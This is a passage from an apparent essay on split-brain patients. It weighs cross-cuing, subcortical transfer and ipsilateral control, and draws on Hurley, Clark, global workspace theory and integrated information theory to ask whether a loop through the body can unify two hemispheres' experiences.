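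Ipsilateral control cannot explain spoken answers, as Volz and colleagues concede. When DDC said aloud where a stimulus on the left had been, either the information had reached the speaking hemisphere or the right hemisphere was producing the words. Schechter and Bayne (2021), in *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*, conclude that any of the same three mechanisms could have produced DDC's answers and that it is unclear which did.

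### What each route predicts

The table shows what to expect when the hemisphere that received the stimulus does not normally control the hand or voice giving the answer.

| | Cross-cuing | Subcortical transfer | Ipsilateral motor control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Good if the eyes or other muscles are free to move | Good even when the body is still | Good when the patient points |
| Identity | Good only if the patient knows the possible answers or has a detailed code | Poor for details, perhaps good for a broad category | Good when the patient points to a matching picture |
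| Fingers | Normal once the answer has crossed | Normal once the answer has crossed | Clumsy, and poor when each answer needs a different finger |
| Speech about the left side | Possible | Possible | No help |
| Reaction time | Longer, and perhaps longer still with more possible answers | Slightly longer | About the same |

Pointing to a location with the arm is therefore a poor test, because all three routes can produce it. Spoken reports of identity are more useful because they exclude ipsilateral control and are hard for the other two routes to convey. If a patient points equally well with both arms but, when the arm is strapped down, cannot press the correct key with a finger on the same side as the hemisphere that received the stimulus, that hemisphere was probably moving the same-side arm directly.

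The table leaves out one explanation because it does not involve one hemisphere informing the other. A right hemisphere that has gained some control of speech, as J.W.'s seems to have done, can say the answer itself.

### DDC works one step at a time

If DDC could report a shape on either side in speech, he should in principle have been able to report both shapes and then say whether they were the same, but he couldn't. The 2023 study addresses this puzzle. His surgeon had removed the whole corpus callosum and most of the anterior commissure. He had no other brain damage, and his IQ was in the normal range.

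In the first experiment, two shapes appeared for 0.12 seconds, either on the same side or on opposite sides. Each was a square, a circle or a triangle. DDC said "same" or "different" and rated his confidence from 1 to 3. He did better than chance when the shapes were on the same side but not when they were on opposite sides. Yet he gave the highest confidence rating on 52% of the opposite-side trials and only 21% of the same-side trials. His confidence matched his accuracy only when both shapes were on the same side.

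One reason may be that the shapes on opposite sides were nearer the centre. Each was 7 degrees from where he was looking, while the outer shape of a pair on one side was 21 degrees away, where vision is much less sharp. Healthy people also find the central arrangement easier, as DDC said he did. He apparently judged how clearly he had seen the shapes and had no sign that the comparison itself had failed.

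In the second experiment, the stimuli came in two steps. First, a square or a circle appeared on one side. After the experimenter had checked that DDC was looking at the centre again, a question mark or an X appeared on the same side or the other one. DDC had to choose "X" if it was an X, and say which shape had appeared earlier if it was a question mark. He was right on 80.8% of trials when the two stimuli were on opposite sides and 74.2% when they were on the same side. On question-mark trials, the only ones that required him to remember the shape, he scored 68.7% and 58.7% respectively.

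These scores are too low to support the researchers' description of DDC's memory for the first shape as almost perfect. They report that both scores are better than chance, apparently taking chance to be one in three because there were three possible answers. But DDC rarely made mistakes when an X appeared, so on a question-mark trial he was usually choosing only between the square and the circle. If chance is one in two, 58.7% of about 48 trials is not reliably better than guessing. The 68.7% score is still better than chance, so some information did get across.

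The comparison between same-side and opposite-side trials is also imperfect because DDC always answered in speech. When the shape and the question mark both appeared on the left, the left hemisphere still needed information about the shape before it could name it. Half of the same-side trials therefore required a transfer between hemispheres, just as the opposite-side trials did. Separate scores for shapes on the left and shapes on the right would be more informative than the averages.

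Pinto's group credited DDC's success to the slow, deliberate route they had proposed, and suggested that it carries something more abstract than an image, such as the idea of a circle or its name. They gave two arguments against cuing. First, they said, the pause between the stimuli could not explain the success, because an earlier patient with a partly cut callosum had also failed to match stimuli after a delay. Second, the speaking hemisphere would have had to question the other one on only some trials, which the patient would surely have noticed.

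The second argument is weak if cues can become automatic, though L.B. did notice himself counting. The experiment's design also allowed a much simpler cue. After the second stimulus, a screen showed a square, a circle and an X until DDC answered. His right hemisphere could have turned his eyes to the shape it had received, and his left hemisphere could then have named whatever he was looking at. The researchers discarded trials with eye movements larger than about 1.3 degrees, but the rule, as they describe it, applied during the flashes and not while he chose an answer.

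This cue would also explain why DDC failed the first experiment. With one shape on each side, neither hemisphere had the answer, so neither could look at it. No published result shows that he used his eyes this way. Researchers could test this by removing the response screen or having him keep his eyes on the centre until he had spoken.

### Naming without comparing, and comparing without naming

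If a single route carried information between the hemispheres in every patient, those who could name things on the left should also be the best at comparing them with things on the right. Johnson found instead that the patients who were best at one task tended to be the worst at the other.

L.B. could name two stimuli, one on each side, but could not say before naming them whether they were the same. If the name of the left stimulus had reached his left hemisphere by then, comparing the two should have been easy. His right hemisphere may have spoken that name itself, as Johnson suspected, or the name may have become available only after a slow search, like his counting through digits. Once he had said both names aloud, both hemispheres could hear and compare them.

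N.G. could tell whether two stimuli matched, in appearance or in name, but she could not name the one on the left. In her case, some information probably did cross between the hemispheres. The stimulus on the right gave her left hemisphere a single candidate, so it needed only a yes or no to decide whether the left stimulus matched. Naming the left stimulus without a candidate would have required much more information. This fits Myers's later finding that N.G. could name digits on the left only after she had seen the possible digits.

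The yes-or-no answer could have come from a cue or from a faint signal inside the brain. Neither explanation fits L.B. well, because he was very good at picking an item from a short list and should have found a yes-or-no comparison easy. Patients may also approach the tasks differently. DDC's confidence suggests that a patient may not look for a way around a problem he has not noticed.

Johnson's other tests separate the routes by response speed. When patients only had to classify a stimulus, for example as an odd or even number, they responded as quickly to stimuli on the left as to those on the right, and three of the four answered accurately. When they had to name the stimulus, they were slower for those on the left, except with faces. Johnson suggested that the left hemisphere classified the stimuli on the left with the help of midbrain pathways, and that the right hemisphere named them.

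A fast answer to an odd-or-even question is hard to explain by cuing. The answer carries one bit, the same as the choice between two digits that delayed L.B. and C.C., so cuing should delay it too. But the patient could also answer without delay if the right hemisphere could say simple words such as "odd". An experimenter could rule this out by having the patient answer with a finger of the right hand, which the right hemisphere can hardly control.

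De Haan and colleagues report that split-brain patients in a study by Eviatar and Zaidel could identify letters in either half of the visual field with either hand but mostly could not compare them across the centre, a pattern that resembles DDC's. N.G.'s comparisons, L.B.'s names and the chimeric faces each seem to need a different explanation, so a finding about one patient is poor evidence about how another does the same task.

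### Recording the eyes, the muscles and the brain

Besides recording the eyes and muscles, Volz and colleagues proposed recording the brain to see what each hemisphere contributes. Together, these recordings would let researchers check the order of events. Suppose a picture appears on the left and the patient names it. If the information crossed inside the brain, the left hemisphere should begin to respond to the picture before any muscle moves in a way that depends on it. If the information crossed by a cue, the movement should come first.

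Electrodes on the scalp (EEG) can time brain activity to within milliseconds but locate it only roughly. Functional MRI locates activity better but times it much less precisely, so it could not settle the order of events alone. EEG combined with electrodes on the face, throat and hands would suit the question better. Everybody makes small movements, so to show cross-cuing, a researcher would need to be able to predict from the muscle recordings which picture had appeared, and to find that the patient named it wrongly when that signal was missing or misleading.

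Interfering with the cue would test whether the patient needed it. The patient could keep his eyes on the centre until he had answered, repeat a syllable to occupy the tongue and throat, and press steadily on a pad with both hands. This should impair answers that depend on cues but mostly spare those that depend on a pathway inside the brain. Because extra tasks distract everyone, the researcher would have to compare the drop in accuracy with the drop on trials where the hemisphere that received the picture also gave the answer.

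Reaction times are the easiest measurement to take and perhaps the most neglected. A researcher could vary the number of possible answers from two to eight and time the spoken replies for each side. If the left-side delay grew with the number of possible answers, as L.B.'s did with larger digits, that would suggest a search through candidates. A small, constant delay would fit a signal crossing inside the brain, and no delay would suggest that the right hemisphere was producing the speech itself.

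Nobody appears to have published a test that records the eyes, muscles and brain together in this way. In *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), the University of Amsterdam announced that Pinto planned to test more split-brain patients, whose numbers were falling quickly, but the 2023 study again relied on DDC. There are still patients to test. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* analysed brain scans from 2018 and 2019 of six people aged 40 to 60, five of whom had a completely cut callosum.

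More recently, *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* described BT, the first surprising case in a new group of patients. He performed like a person with an intact brain on tasks that normally reveal a split. His scan and the surgeon's report showed that a small part of the splenium had survived. Because part of the usual connection remained, his results could be explained without cuing or a midbrain pathway. Any test meant to distinguish cuing from a midbrain pathway would therefore have to begin with a scan that can detect a few remaining fibres.

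## Whether a loop through the body can join two experiences

If recordings of the eyes, muscles and brain confirmed that split-brain patients cue themselves all day, that would explain why they manage so well at home. It would not settle whether the cues join the experiences of the two hemispheres or only coordinate two separate sets of experiences. Philosophers who think the cues can join them usually start from a proposal about when the division happens.

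### A division that lasts as long as the experiment

In *Commissurotomy, Consciousness and Unity of Mind* (1981), the philosopher Charles Marks proposed that a patient normally has a single stream of consciousness, and has two only while an experimenter is sending different information to each hemisphere. Michael Tye defended a similar view in *Consciousness and Persons* (2003). On this view, both kinds of evidence show what they seem to show, because a patient who is divided while failing to combine KEY and RING can be undivided while cooking dinner.

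Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, had already considered this idea as one possible answer to how many minds a patient has. According to *Persons, brain bisection, and the unity of consciousness*, University of Notre Dame course notes on his paper, the problem with this answer is that the experiments do not change the patient's physiology. Nagel also found a fault in each of the other answers and concluded that the question has no answer.

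Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, states the objection more explicitly. He calls Marks and Tye's view contextualist because it makes the number of streams depend on the patient's circumstances. But if the structure of a person's brain fixes which of her experiences go together, walking into a laboratory cannot change the number of streams, because it does not change that structure.

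A contextualist could answer that brain activity changes even though the wiring doesn't. Perhaps the demands of the experiment split one stream of consciousness in two, and the two reunite when the demands end. Bayne finds this unpromising because hard mental work does not normally split consciousness. But people with an intact callosum keep their hemispheres connected however hard they work, which weakens the comparison. Bayne also says that too little is known about the neural basis of consciousness to rule the proposal out.

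Tye can also appeal to his view that the unity of consciousness is a relation between the contents of experience, where most accounts make it a relation between separate experiences. Bayne's *Divided brains and unified phenomenology* (2005), a review of Tye's book, describes and criticises this view. If unity concerns contents, it is less surprising that an experimenter could disrupt it by changing what each hemisphere receives. But two contents still need some physical link to become parts of one whole, and it is not obvious what that link would be in a patient at home.

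The division may also appear outside experiments. In *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*, Koch describes an interview that the neurologist Victor Mark filmed with a split-brain patient. Mark asked how many seizures she had had since her operation. Her right hand held up two fingers, and her left hand reached over and forced them down. After several more attempts she raised three fingers on one hand and one on the other, and when Mark pointed this out, she said that her left hand often did things on its own. The two hands then fought until she burst into tears.

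Nobody had flashed anything to one side of a screen, and both hemispheres could presumably see all the fingers. A person with one stream of consciousness can hesitate between two numbers, so the film does not prove that she had two streams. But it poses a problem for the view that division appears only when an experimenter controls what each hemisphere receives.

### Hurley's person without a callosum

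In his objection, Nagel assumes that a change in consciousness would require a change in the brain. But in the laboratory, the experimenter changes something outside the brain by blocking the bodily routes through which one hemisphere could inform the other. Susan Hurley argued in *Consciousness in Action* (1998) that such routes could be part of what unifies a person's consciousness.

Hurley starts from the claim that no additional experience or thought can join two experiences. Ward explains the argument in *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* with two mental states, one representing an object as a pencil and the other representing it as red. Adding a third state, with the content that the first two belong together, leaves three states to join instead of two. Hurley calls this the "just more content" argument.

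When L.B. made a triangle with his hands, his left hemisphere gained new information, but this only added to the content on the left. If cues can join experiences at all, they must do so as part of the machinery that produces the experiences, not through the messages they carry.

Hurley also argued that the unity of experiences cannot consist in what it is like to have them together. Suppose you had one experience of a sound and two visual experiences exactly alike, and the sound was unified with only one of them. You couldn't tell by introspection which one it was, or even that there were two. Bayne uses the same case to argue the opposite. He says unity must make a difference to what experience is like, so a subject cannot have two experiences exactly alike at the same time.

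If neither content nor feeling can explain what joins two experiences, the obvious candidate is the physical organisation of the system. Hurley used a thought experiment to ask how far that organisation could extend. In it, a woman is born without a corpus callosum. As a baby, she turns her eyes and head towards whatever interests her, so both hemispheres take it in. She picks up smaller movements as she grows, until whatever one hemisphere receives reliably affects what the other does. She has always lived this way and does not notice that she is making these movements.

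In most people nerve fibres carry this information, and nobody takes those fibres as evidence of two subjects. In the imagined woman, movement carries it instead. If the woman's behaviour is as well integrated as anyone else's, Hurley saw no reason why a route that leaves the skull should count for less than one that stays inside. She described a conscious subject as a "dynamic singularity in the field of causal flows", centred on the organism but without a boundary at the skin. This is a dense cluster of causes that feed back on one another, and it may include muscles and nearby objects.

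Some people are born without a corpus callosum, and they usually show far fewer signs of disconnection than surgical patients. This doesn't confirm Hurley's argument, because a brain that develops without a callosum probably strengthens its other pathways. She had to imagine a case in which movement alone joined the experiences of the two hemispheres.

### Deliberate and automatic cues

Two friends can also coordinate by watching each other, so Hurley needed a way to distinguish the imagined woman from a pair of people. Her test was whether the cuing is deliberate. If one hemisphere moves a hand to inform the other, two agents are communicating and cooperating. If the movement is automatic and not intended as a signal, it can be part of how a single subject works.

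Ward describes two levels in Hurley's work that help to explain the test. The personal level covers people and what they do, and the subpersonal level covers the processes that make this possible. Deliberate cuing happens at the personal level, and the intention behind it is itself a mental state that would need to be joined with the others. An automatic cue operates at the subpersonal level, as the callosum does.

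Yet automatic exchange is common between separate people. Experienced dance partners adjust to small shifts in each other's weight without deciding to, and could not say afterwards what they responded to. A deliberate signal can also involve only one person, as when someone leaves her keys in her shoe to remind herself of a letter. Cuing that passes Hurley's test could therefore involve either one subject or two. She claimed only that automatic cuing *can* belong to one subject, and her argument needs something more to show that it does.

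### Downey's five levels of skill

Hurley argued that a patient could be unified in this way, and Downey argues that actual patients are. Downey traces a patient's growing skill at cross-cuing through five levels, of which only the highest meets Hurley's test. Five-level accounts of skill go back to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who used learning to drive as an example. The right-hand column of the table gives a possible example of each level in cross-cuing.

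| Level | Learning to drive | Cross-cuing |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Changes gear at a fixed speed | Changes an answer whenever the head shakes |
| Advanced beginner | Also listens to the engine | Notices that a tense face tends to go with a wrong answer |
| Competent | Works out how fast to take a particular bend | Chooses a movement that suits the task, such as pointing with the chin |
| Proficient | Feels that the car is going too fast, then decides what to do | Senses at once where something is, then decides how to respond |
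| Expert | Slows down without thinking about it | Responds to something on the left without noticing the movement that gave its position |

On this account, a patient long after surgery is an expert at cuing herself. At home she does so all the time and her perception is unified, but in the laboratory the experimenter blocks her cues and the division returns. Downey can therefore keep Marks and Tye's claim and still answer Nagel, because something physical changes when the experiment begins, though partly outside the brain. The account also implies that patients should be most divided soon after surgery, before they have had any practice. That fits the trouble patients have with their left hands in the first weeks, but recovery from the operation would also explain why that trouble fades.

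The evidence that patients have reached the highest level comes largely from Bogen's short notes on a few people, and it fits the middle of the scale better. N.G. paused to point with her chin and stopped when the examiners asked her to. L.B. knew that he was counting. R.M., who kept saying "pencil", may not have had the skill. No note describes one patient going from using a cue deliberately to using it automatically. J.W. comes closest, since his naming of digits improved over several years, but his cues still failed when a digit was not on the list.

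A deeper difficulty in looking for experts is that an examiner could hardly tell an expert's cue from a signal that crosses through the midbrain. Downey can interpret DDC's quick answers with either hand as mastery of cuing, but nobody has shown that DDC was using cues.

### What joint access leaves out

Downey's argument concerns access consciousness. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that the same contents become available on both sides, which leaves open whether the experiences belong together.

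Bayne discusses the key-ring experiment and defends a principle he calls closure. If a subject has unified experiences with contents A and B, the subject also has an experience with the combined content A and B. Let K be the right hemisphere's experience of seeing KEY, and R the left hemisphere's experience of seeing RING. Suppose a very good cue lets the left hemisphere work out the missing word. The left hemisphere then has a new state, K′, the thought that the other word was "key". It can combine K′ with R, and the patient may say "key ring". K′ and R may well be unified, but nothing in the exchange has joined K to R.

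A defender of Downey could imagine a cue so rich that K′ had exactly the same content as K. Bayne identifies an experience by its content, subject and time, so K and K′ would then be one experience if the patient is one subject, and two if she is two subjects. The same goes for a patient who looks around her kitchen until both hemispheres have received the whole scene. We could therefore use matching contents to count the experiences only if we already knew the number of subjects.

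Conversely, Bayne and Chalmers suggested that a patient might experience KEY and RING together without being able to use them together. They relied on a study in which George Sperling briefly showed people rows of letters. The subjects could name only some of the letters but said they had seen more. By 2008 Bayne had doubts, because split-brain patients do not say they had fleeting experiences they couldn't report. A limit on how much a person can report also doesn't explain the pattern of responses, since picking out a ring with the left hand is no harder than picking out a key.

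Alter, in *Access disunity without phenomenal disunity*, still defends the possibility that the patients' access is divided but their experience is not. He questions Tye's comparison of the patients to people with blindsight, who respond to things they say they cannot see. If Alter is right, the patients' failures in the laboratory do not show that their experience is divided, and there may be no division for cues to repair. Downey's argument requires both that blocking the cues divides experience as well as access and that restoring them reunites experience.

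### Causing an experience and being part of it

Many philosophers accept that movement shapes experience but deny that it can be part of an experience. Clark (2009), in *Spreading the Joy?*, explains the difference with the example of turning one's head. The turn brings something new into view and so changes what the person experiences. But the new experience may depend entirely on the brain activity that follows, in which case the movement only caused it. Externalism about consciousness requires the stronger claim that movement can be part of the experience.

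Clark is an unlikely opponent because he and Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if she relies on it constantly and consults it fluently. He thinks the argument applies to beliefs a person holds without currently thinking of them, but not to conscious experience.

One of Clark's examples bears on Downey's use of skill. Blind people can wear a camera that drives a grid of small stimulators on the back or the tongue. After practice, they report something more like seeing than touch, and duck when a ball comes towards them, but only if they moved the camera themselves while practising. The philosopher Alva Noë took this to show that the experience consists partly in the active exchange between body and world. Clark replies that moving the camera may only have trained the brain to produce the experience unaided. Years of cross-cuing might likewise have trained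 each hemisphere to read the other's signals without making those signals part of anyone's experience.

He also imagines a freak accident that produces an exact copy of your brain, with activity that unfolds exactly as yours does. If the copy would have the same experiences, your body and surroundings only cause your experiences and are not part of them. Hurley would not accept this test, because some patterns of brain activity might be impossible in nature without a body and a world to sustain them. Clark compares this to an orchestra that can play in a certain way only with its conductor. He considers Hurley's point the best argument on the other side, and says that the line between causing an experience and being part of it is unclear here. Madary, in *Showtime at the Cartesian Theater?*, goes further, arguing that critics who accuse Hurley and Noë of confusing causes of experience with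 parts of it have missed how dynamical explanations motivate Hurley's view.

The duplicate test works less well for unity than for a single experience such as seeing red. Suppose someone removed a healthy woman's corpus callosum and put a device in each hemisphere that delivered, from a recording made in advance, exactly the impulses the callosum would have delivered. Each hemisphere's activity would be the same as if the callosum were intact. If her experiences were still unified, then two hemispheres that never affect each other could share one experience, presumably even from different cities, which few people would accept. If her experiences were no longer unified, then an actual connection matters to unity, even though removing it changed nothing inside either hemisphere.

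So the difference between causing an experience and being part of one does not by itself rule out joining two experiences through the body. Someone who thinks the callosum joins experiences but a loop through the muscles can't has to explain what the callosum has that the loop lacks.

### The speed of muscles

Clark's answer is speed and detail. Conscious experience probably depends on very fast processing that combines signals from many sources, he argues, and only the brain and the rest of the central nervous system can do this. The body responds to slow changes in a signal and smooths out quick ones, in the way that engineers describe with a low-pass filter. For the simplest such filter, the fraction of a signal that gets through is

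g = 1 / √(1 + (2πfτ)²),

where f is how many times a second the signal rises and falls, and τ is how long the filter takes to respond. As an illustration, take a muscle with τ = 0.05 seconds. A command that varies twice a second gets through at about 85% of its full strength, and one that varies 40 times a second gets through at about 8%. Nerve cells often fire in rhythms of around 40 cycles a second, and some theories connect those rhythms with the combining of features into a single perception. In the 200 to 300 milliseconds by which L.B. and C.C. were slower to name a digit on the left, such a rhythm would go through 8 to 12 cycles.

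This is a good reason to doubt that movement can replace the callosum in living patients, but it depends on a contested view of what consciousness requires. Clark himself, in his title, places the machinery of consciousness only "(probably)" in the head. The eyes also move much faster than the limbs, though still far too slowly to follow a 40-cycle rhythm.

Vold, in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, objects that Clark's reason is poorly grounded and would no longer hold given foreseeable technology. If a device outside the skull were fast enough and carried enough information, Clark would have no reason left to treat it differently from nerve fibres. This objection helps Hurley in principle, because it makes the location of a connection irrelevant. But it doesn't help Downey, whose patients have only ordinary muscles to signal with.

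Defenders of Hurley's general approach have also complained that Clark treats it as a guess about the mechanisms behind experience, when it is meant to explain what perceiving is. That complaint may be fair for their work on perception, but the split-brain dispute is about mechanisms, because the question is which connections could perform the function of the missing fibres.

### Twins who share a body

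Some conjoined twins have two heads but one pair of arms and one pair of legs, and each twin feels and controls only her own side. Together they can walk, swim and type, which requires each to respond to the other's movements quickly and mostly without thinking. This seems to satisfy Hurley's test. If automatic exchange through a shared body joins experiences, it should join theirs. Yet such twins speak for themselves, disagree, and can each have thoughts that the other doesn't know about.

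The same problem arises without a shared body in any group, such as a rowing crew, whose members have practised together until they respond to one another without deliberate signals. In these groups it is even harder to believe that the members' experiences have become one.

A defender of Hurley can reply that a patient's hemispheres exchange far more than twins or rowers do, because the hemispheres pass on what they see, hear and intend throughout the day, while twins mostly coordinate movement. That claim is uncertain, because the cues researchers have measured convey very little. Twins can also talk to each other in full sentences, which convey much more than any cue from a patient's right hemisphere.

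Another reply is that each twin already has a complete perspective. She sees the whole scene in front of her without her sister's help, whereas each of the patient's hemispheres receives only half of the visual field. But needing information from someone does not make their experience yours. A person who has lost sight in the left half of the visual field could rely on a companion to describe it constantly, and they would still be two people.

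A patient's hemispheres share one brain stem and one cycle of sleeping and waking, and emotions spread from one side to the other. The twins share none of these, which may explain why a patient seems more like one person than the twins do. But these are all connections inside the head, so anyone who uses them to answer the objection concedes that the loop through the body is not enough.

Connections inside the head don't always settle whether experiences are joined, either. The Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their brains at the thalamus, a relay station beneath the cortex. Their family and doctors report that each can sometimes sense what the other sees or feels, yet most people still describe them as two girls. Perhaps the bridge carries too little information to join their experiences, or perhaps two subjects can share some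 experiences. Either possibility makes it harder to state a simple rule about which connections join experiences.

### Two global workspaces

Theories of consciousness offer a more systematic way to ask what a connection must do. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, and Dehaene and his colleagues developed it into an account of the brain. In this theory, many specialised systems recognise faces, plan movements, understand words and so on, mostly unconsciously. Their results compete for a place in a workspace of limited capacity. The winning content becomes conscious when the workspace broadcasts it to all the specialised systems at once. In brain recordings, this broadcast appears as a sudden, self-sustaining burst of activity across distant areas, roughly 300 milliseconds after a stimulus.

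For two systems to have a single workspace, contents from both sides would have to compete for the same place, and the winner would have to become available to the specialised systems on both sides. A loop through the body, at the measured rate of a few bits a second, shares contents poorly. In the time a picture of a tree takes to spread through the right hemisphere, the left could receive roughly the answer to one yes-or-no question. The left would then broadcast its own interpretation of that answer, such as a teepee, so there would be two broadcasts, one influenced by the other.

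A split-brain patient's hemispheres seem to compete for something. Bayne cites an experiment by Pashler and colleagues, who concluded that even after surgery the two hemispheres cannot choose actions independently at the same time. Holtzman and Gazzaniga also found that giving one hemisphere a demanding task could impair the other. The most likely cause of this competition is the intact structures beneath the cortex, so it need not involve any cue.

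Bayne doubts that the surgery produces two completely separate workspaces. N.G. could match a pattern in her left hand with one shown on the right, but could not match a pattern in her right hand with one shown on the left. If her workspaces were completely separate, she should have failed at both tasks. She had no callosum connecting her hemispheres in either task, so some contents must be more widely available than others.

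This theory is about how information becomes available, and it gives nerve tissue no special status. A loop through the body could therefore unite two workspaces if it carried enough information quickly enough. Speech comes closest, but only from the left hemisphere to the right if the right can't speak. The right hemisphere would then receive much of what the left broadcasts, while the left would receive only hints in return.

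Common input doesn't unite the workspaces either. When a cup stays in view, both hemispheres can broadcast information about it, but each workspace receives that information separately.

### Integrated information and the weakest link

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, starts from cause and effect. A physical system is conscious to the extent that its present state affects its own past and future possibilities as a whole, over and above what its parts do separately. To measure this, the theorist cuts the system in two by replacing the influences across the cut with random noise, and calculates how much difference the cut makes. She repeats this for every possible cut and keeps the one that makes the least difference. In simplified form,

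φ(S) = min over all cuts c of D(S, S cut by c),

where S is the system, D measures the difference that a cut makes, and φ is the system's integrated information. A system is therefore only as integrated as its weakest link. The theory also has an exclusion rule. Where candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ is conscious.

We can call the hemispheres A and B and ignore, for now, the structures beneath the cortex. If the candidate system is just A and B, the muscles lie outside it, and the theory treats whatever lies outside a system as a fixed background. A and B then have no influence on each other, so cutting them apart makes no difference and φ(A + B) = 0.

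To count the loop at all, one has to include the body parts that carry the signals. Call these M. The candidate is now A + M + B, and one of the available cuts runs through M. Since φ takes the least damaging cut,

φ(A + M + B) ≤ D(cut through M).

A slow loop that carries a few bits a second makes little difference to what either hemisphere does from moment to moment, so the right-hand side is small. Each hemisphere almost certainly has a much higher φ than the larger system that includes the body, because its internal connections are dense. By the exclusion rule, A and B are then two conscious systems, and the larger system is not conscious. The loop changes each hemisphere's experience by changing its input, but it cannot join the two experiences.

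Koch, who has long supported the theory, likewise writes that the surgery leaves "two conscious minds in one skull". He accepts that the hemispheres can cue each other unconsciously, but does not think this makes one mind accessible to the other.

Real patients are less clear-cut because the thalamus and brain stem still connect the hemispheres. A stronger connection would raise φ for the whole, and if that ever exceeded the φ of each hemisphere, the two conscious systems would become one all at once. No one can calculate which side of the threshold a patient is on, because even thirty units can be divided in two in more than 536 million ways, and a hemisphere has billions of neurons.

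Hurley could not rely on integrated information theory even if the body were much faster, because faster muscles would help only if they became part of the conscious system. Her view allows for that, and so does the theory in principle, but for different reasons. Hurley's view depends on how movement and perception affect each other. In integrated information theory, only physical causes and effects count, and any machinery with the same causal structure would have the same experience.

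Its supporters conclude that if a computer simulating a brain is conscious, its consciousness depends on the chip, and the simulated neurons contribute nothing. Even when a program simulates every neuron, the chip running it can have a completely different causal structure, in which each transistor directly affects only a few others. The same reasoning applies to a simulated body. If two computers ran the two halves of a simulated brain and exchanged messages through a simulated arm, the arm's movement would not connect them, because only the physical links between the machines would count.

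## What unified behaviour shows about the number of subjects

A split-brain patient who cooks dinner while talking on the phone acts like one person. If a loop through the body can't join the experiences of her two hemispheres, she may be two subjects who cooperate well, or she may be one subject, perhaps because structures beneath the cortex still unify her consciousness. Her behaviour is evidence for either possibility only if it is more likely under that one than under the other.

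### Weighing one subject against two

Statisticians compare hypotheses with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Let B stand for the observation that a patient behaves like a single agent. Then

P(one | B) / P(two | B) = [P(B | one) / P(B | two)] × [P(one) / P(two)].

The last fraction is the odds before anyone observes her, and the left-hand side is the odds afterwards. "Two" here means two subjects who share a body, look at the same scene and cue each other. Two subjects who fought over the body would be much easier to rule out. Holtzman and colleagues pointed out that if the hemispheres competed for control, the patient should be in constant conflict, and that if one dominated, she should neglect half of her surroundings. Experimenters can produce either state in the laboratory, but neither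 is usual at home.

Reuter-Lorenz and Miller, in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Laterality*, explain how two subjects could avoid conflict. Some patients' hands struggle against each other after surgery, but this becomes rarer with time. Experiments show that each hemisphere can block the other's responses, so the one that is better at a task can take charge of it. The hemispheres also see the same surroundings and share many emotions, so they would seldom disagree about much.

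Nobody has measured the probabilities in the formula, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose one subject would behave in a unified way on 99% of ordinary days, and two cooperating subjects would do so on 90%. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely would end up 52% confident that the patient is one subject.

Later days of normal behaviour add very little evidence. If two subjects have learned to cooperate well enough to get through one ordinary day, they will probably get through the next one too. Multiplying the daily ratio of 1.1 over a hundred days gives 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, but this wrongly treats each day as an independent test.

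Bayne would object to the figure of 90%. In *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, he considers the reply that patients act normally at home because both streams of consciousness have the same contents there. He answers that the two streams might share perceptions but would presumably differ in thoughts, emotions and intentions, and that these differences should show up in behaviour. If two subjects would manage a normal day only 30% of the time, the ratio rises to 3.3 and the confidence in one subject to 77%. The evidence from daily life therefore depends heavily on how well two subjects could cooperate, and cross-cuing, common input and the ability to block each other's responses all make cooperation easier.

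### One answer from two hemispheres

The hemispheres may need to share very little to give a joint answer. In one laboratory test, researchers showed a patient two letters, one on each side, and asked whether either was a vowel. Sergent found that the patient said "yes" and "no" equally quickly, and concluded that the hemispheres were exchanging information through deeper brain structures.

Gazzaniga (1987), in *Perceptual and Attentional Processes Following Callosal Section in Humans*, suggested a simpler explanation. Each hemisphere presses "yes" if it receives a vowel. If neither presses "yes", one of them eventually presses "no". Each hemisphere needs to know only that no answer has come yet, not which letter the other received.

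On this account, patients should take longer to answer "no". When Holtzman repeated the test, J.W. and V.P. took about 0.8 seconds to answer when both letters were vowels, and between 1.5 and 1.7 seconds when both were consonants. They were also less accurate with two consonants, at about 75%. A single person also needs longer to be sure that something is absent, so the delay does not prove that the hemispheres were waiting for each other. But the test shows how two systems could give one sensible answer to a question about the whole screen without combining what each had received.

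### A test that blocks the cues

Now suppose an experimenter flashes KEY on the left and RING on the right, hides the patient's hands, records her eyes and muscles, and counts only her first choice from a large set of pictures. If she is one subject who combines what both hemispheres receive, she might choose the key ring 95% of the time. If she is two subjects who cannot cue each other, she might choose it by luck 5% of the time. These figures are also illustrative. Choosing the key ring would have a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and would raise confidence in one subject from 50% to 95%.

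In the actual experiments, patients usually choose a key or a ring, depending on which hand they use. With the same figures, the ratio for this failure is 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19, and confidence that there is only one subject falls to 5%. One well-controlled test can therefore provide much more evidence about the number of subjects than years of ordinary behaviour.

But this calculation assumes that a single subject would combine the words. The patient might instead be one subject whose experiences are not integrated, and such a subject would also fail 95% of the time. Suppose we start with a 50% chance of two subjects, a 25% chance of one subject who combines the words and a 25% chance of one who doesn't. After the failure, the chance of two subjects is about 66%, and nearly all of the remaining 34% is the chance of one subject who doesn't combine them. The failure is strong evidence against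 an ordinary unified mind, but it doesn't help us decide between two subjects and one whose experiences are not integrated.

DDC's ability to report things on either side with either hand falls between the two cases. It would be strong evidence for one subject if the experimenters had blocked every cue, but nobody recorded his eye movements while he answered. If two subjects had a 50% chance of producing his results by cuing, and one subject had a 95% chance, the likelihood ratio in favour of one subject would be only 1.9.

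### Two memories and a divided search

Some experiments give patients tasks that two minds should do better than one. Holtzman and Gazzaniga reported one such memory test in 1985. According to Gazzaniga, a grid of nine cells appeared on each side of the screen, and an X jumped through four cells in each grid, staying in each for 0.15 seconds with half a second between jumps. After a tone, another sequence appeared in only one grid, and the subject had to say whether it matched the earlier sequence in that grid.

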